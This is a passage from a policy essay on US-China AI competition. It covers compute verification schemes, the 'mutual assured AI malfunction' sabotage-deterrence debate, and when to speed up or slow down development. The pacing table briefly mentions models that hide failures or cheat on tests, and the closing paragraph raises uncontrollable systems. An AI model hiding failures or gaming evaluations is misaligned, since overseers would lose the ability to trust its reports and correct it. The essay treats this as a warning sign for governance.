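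| Checking what chips do | Chips keep records that let inspectors confirm which model they trained | Tampering, and the risk of exposing trade secrets |
| Limiting connections | Chips work in small groups with slow links between them, which makes large training runs difficult | Better methods of training across distant groups |
| Watching the people | Embedded evaluators, interviews and protected whistleblowers | A government that controls who talks to inspectors |

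The researcher Yonadav Shavit described the third method in detail in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records, partly by repeating pieces of the training.

Random sampling works well for declared chips. Suppose China declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors pick 500 at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the project is over 99%. But inspectors can't sample chips that China never declared.

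Undeclared chips are therefore the bigger problem. Ten thousand hidden H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law. The Supermicro case alone may have involved 60,000 chips, enough to do this in seven weeks. If algorithms became three times as efficient, even the 10,000 chips could train an equally good model in a little over three months. A ceiling on the size of a training run would have to fall every year to keep the same effect.

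Capping the total compute for AI research is a better target, since a country needs thousands of experiments to find better algorithms. It is also harder to check, because the same chips can run agents for customers or for reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need to see what the work was for, and a company would worry that they were learning how to copy it. Tighter security at AI companies makes this worse, since measures that keep out spies also keep out foreign inspectors. Jointly built equipment inside the data centre could partly solve this by telling inspectors only whether the rules were kept. Designing such equipment and getting both governments to trust it could easily take years, which is a reason to fund the work now, whatever anyone thinks of the current talks.

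Imperfect verification is still useful if it exposes cheating before the cheater gains an advantage that matters. If a hidden project would need a year to reach a dangerous capability and inspectors would probably find it within six months, the other side would probably have at least six months to respond. The same inspectors would be nearly useless if the project needed only three months. A deal that stops both countries well short of the dangerous capability is therefore easier to verify than one that stops them just short of it.

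### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which sees a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it could finish. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and in the extreme it might bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance, so the threat could restrain even rivals who don't trust each other at all. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

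To keep this stable, they want governments to say which projects would provoke an attack, agree on steps short of war, and build large data centres away from cities. Inspections could reassure each side that the other isn't attempting a breakout.

The threat seems partly believable. Data centres are large, hard to defend and dependent on power lines. A state convinced that its rival was months from dominating it would surely consider cutting those lines. But critics see two big problems with relying on the threat.

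One risk of sabotaging a rival's AI projects is escalation. A missile that hits a data centre in Tennessee is an attack on a nuclear power, and a cyberattack meant for one building might black out a city. The weaker side may also feel it has to act early, while sabotage still works. China has fewer large AI sites than the United States, so it has more to lose if the two sabotage each other, and more reason to scatter and hide its chips.

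The other problem is that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line has to be clear and early enough to leave time to act. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that states could meet the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable. Mistakes would be common. Suppose a rival starts a bid for dominance in 5% of years, spies detect it 90% of the time, and they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two thirds of the alarms would be false.

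Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, that states already have strong reasons to spy on each other's AI projects, and that governments can make vague red lines clearer by talking about them. Fully automated AI research is the obvious candidate for a red line. They also think the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race carries its own risk of war and a treaty with no threat behind it depends on trust.

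This answers the complaint about red lines better than the one about escalation. Talks could produce a clearer line, but they wouldn't make it safe to bomb a nuclear power. MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the effort to protect models from theft. It relies on each side being able to see into the other's laboratories, and a company at RAND's fifth security level would be hard to spy on and hard to sabotage. As American security improved, Beijing would have to guess more about what American laboratories were doing, and it might be more tempted to attack the power lines.

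The threat of sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement, though it might support one. A state that breaks a deal should expect its rivals to respond, but cutting off its chips or ending their own restraint would usually be a better first response than an attack. The threat is also a reason for a leading country to go slowly in ways its rival can see.

### When to speed up and when to slow down

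A government will need to adjust the pace as the danger and the lead over China change. It could review both every month or two, using its intelligence on China and reports from embedded evaluators.

| New evidence | Change of pace |
|---|---|
| Models hide failures or cheat on tests, and developers can't explain why | Slow down until they can |
| New generations arrive faster but testing takes as long as before | Slow down |
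| The lead grows, for example because China can rent fewer chips | Slow down, and spend part of the gain on testing |
| China slows down or lets inspectors in | Slow down further, in matching steps |
| Alignment methods keep working on new models, according to outside researchers | Speed up |
| Evaluators stop learning anything useful from the extra time | Speed up |
| The lead shrinks to the reserve | Stop giving up ground, and tighten chip controls and security |
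| Beijing pools its chips in one project or secretly breaks a deal | Match China's pace, but keep the tests that prevent loss of control |

A single leaderboard result should change little. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding showed that one Chinese company had a model that was good at building websites. The reserve would be at risk if several Chinese models came within two months of the American frontier on hard, private tests of research ability.

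Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and wants to keep two of those months in reserve, and evaluators say the next model needs three extra months of work. The United States can take those three months alone. If the model needs twelve, the lead can cover five, and the other seven have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down. American negotiators would then know how much time they needed to secure.

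The hardest case is when the newest models look uncontrollable and China is only weeks behind. Racing would only bring forward the date on which the United States had a system it couldn't control, though supporters of racing would say this is exactly when it must not stop. It would do better to show Beijing the evidence and propose that both sides pause immediately, with whatever inspections they could arrange in a few weeks, since a Chinese developer with a similar model would probably face a similar danger. If China refused, the United States could still defend its networks with earlier, less capable models, and put its best researchers and most of its chips to work on the control problem.
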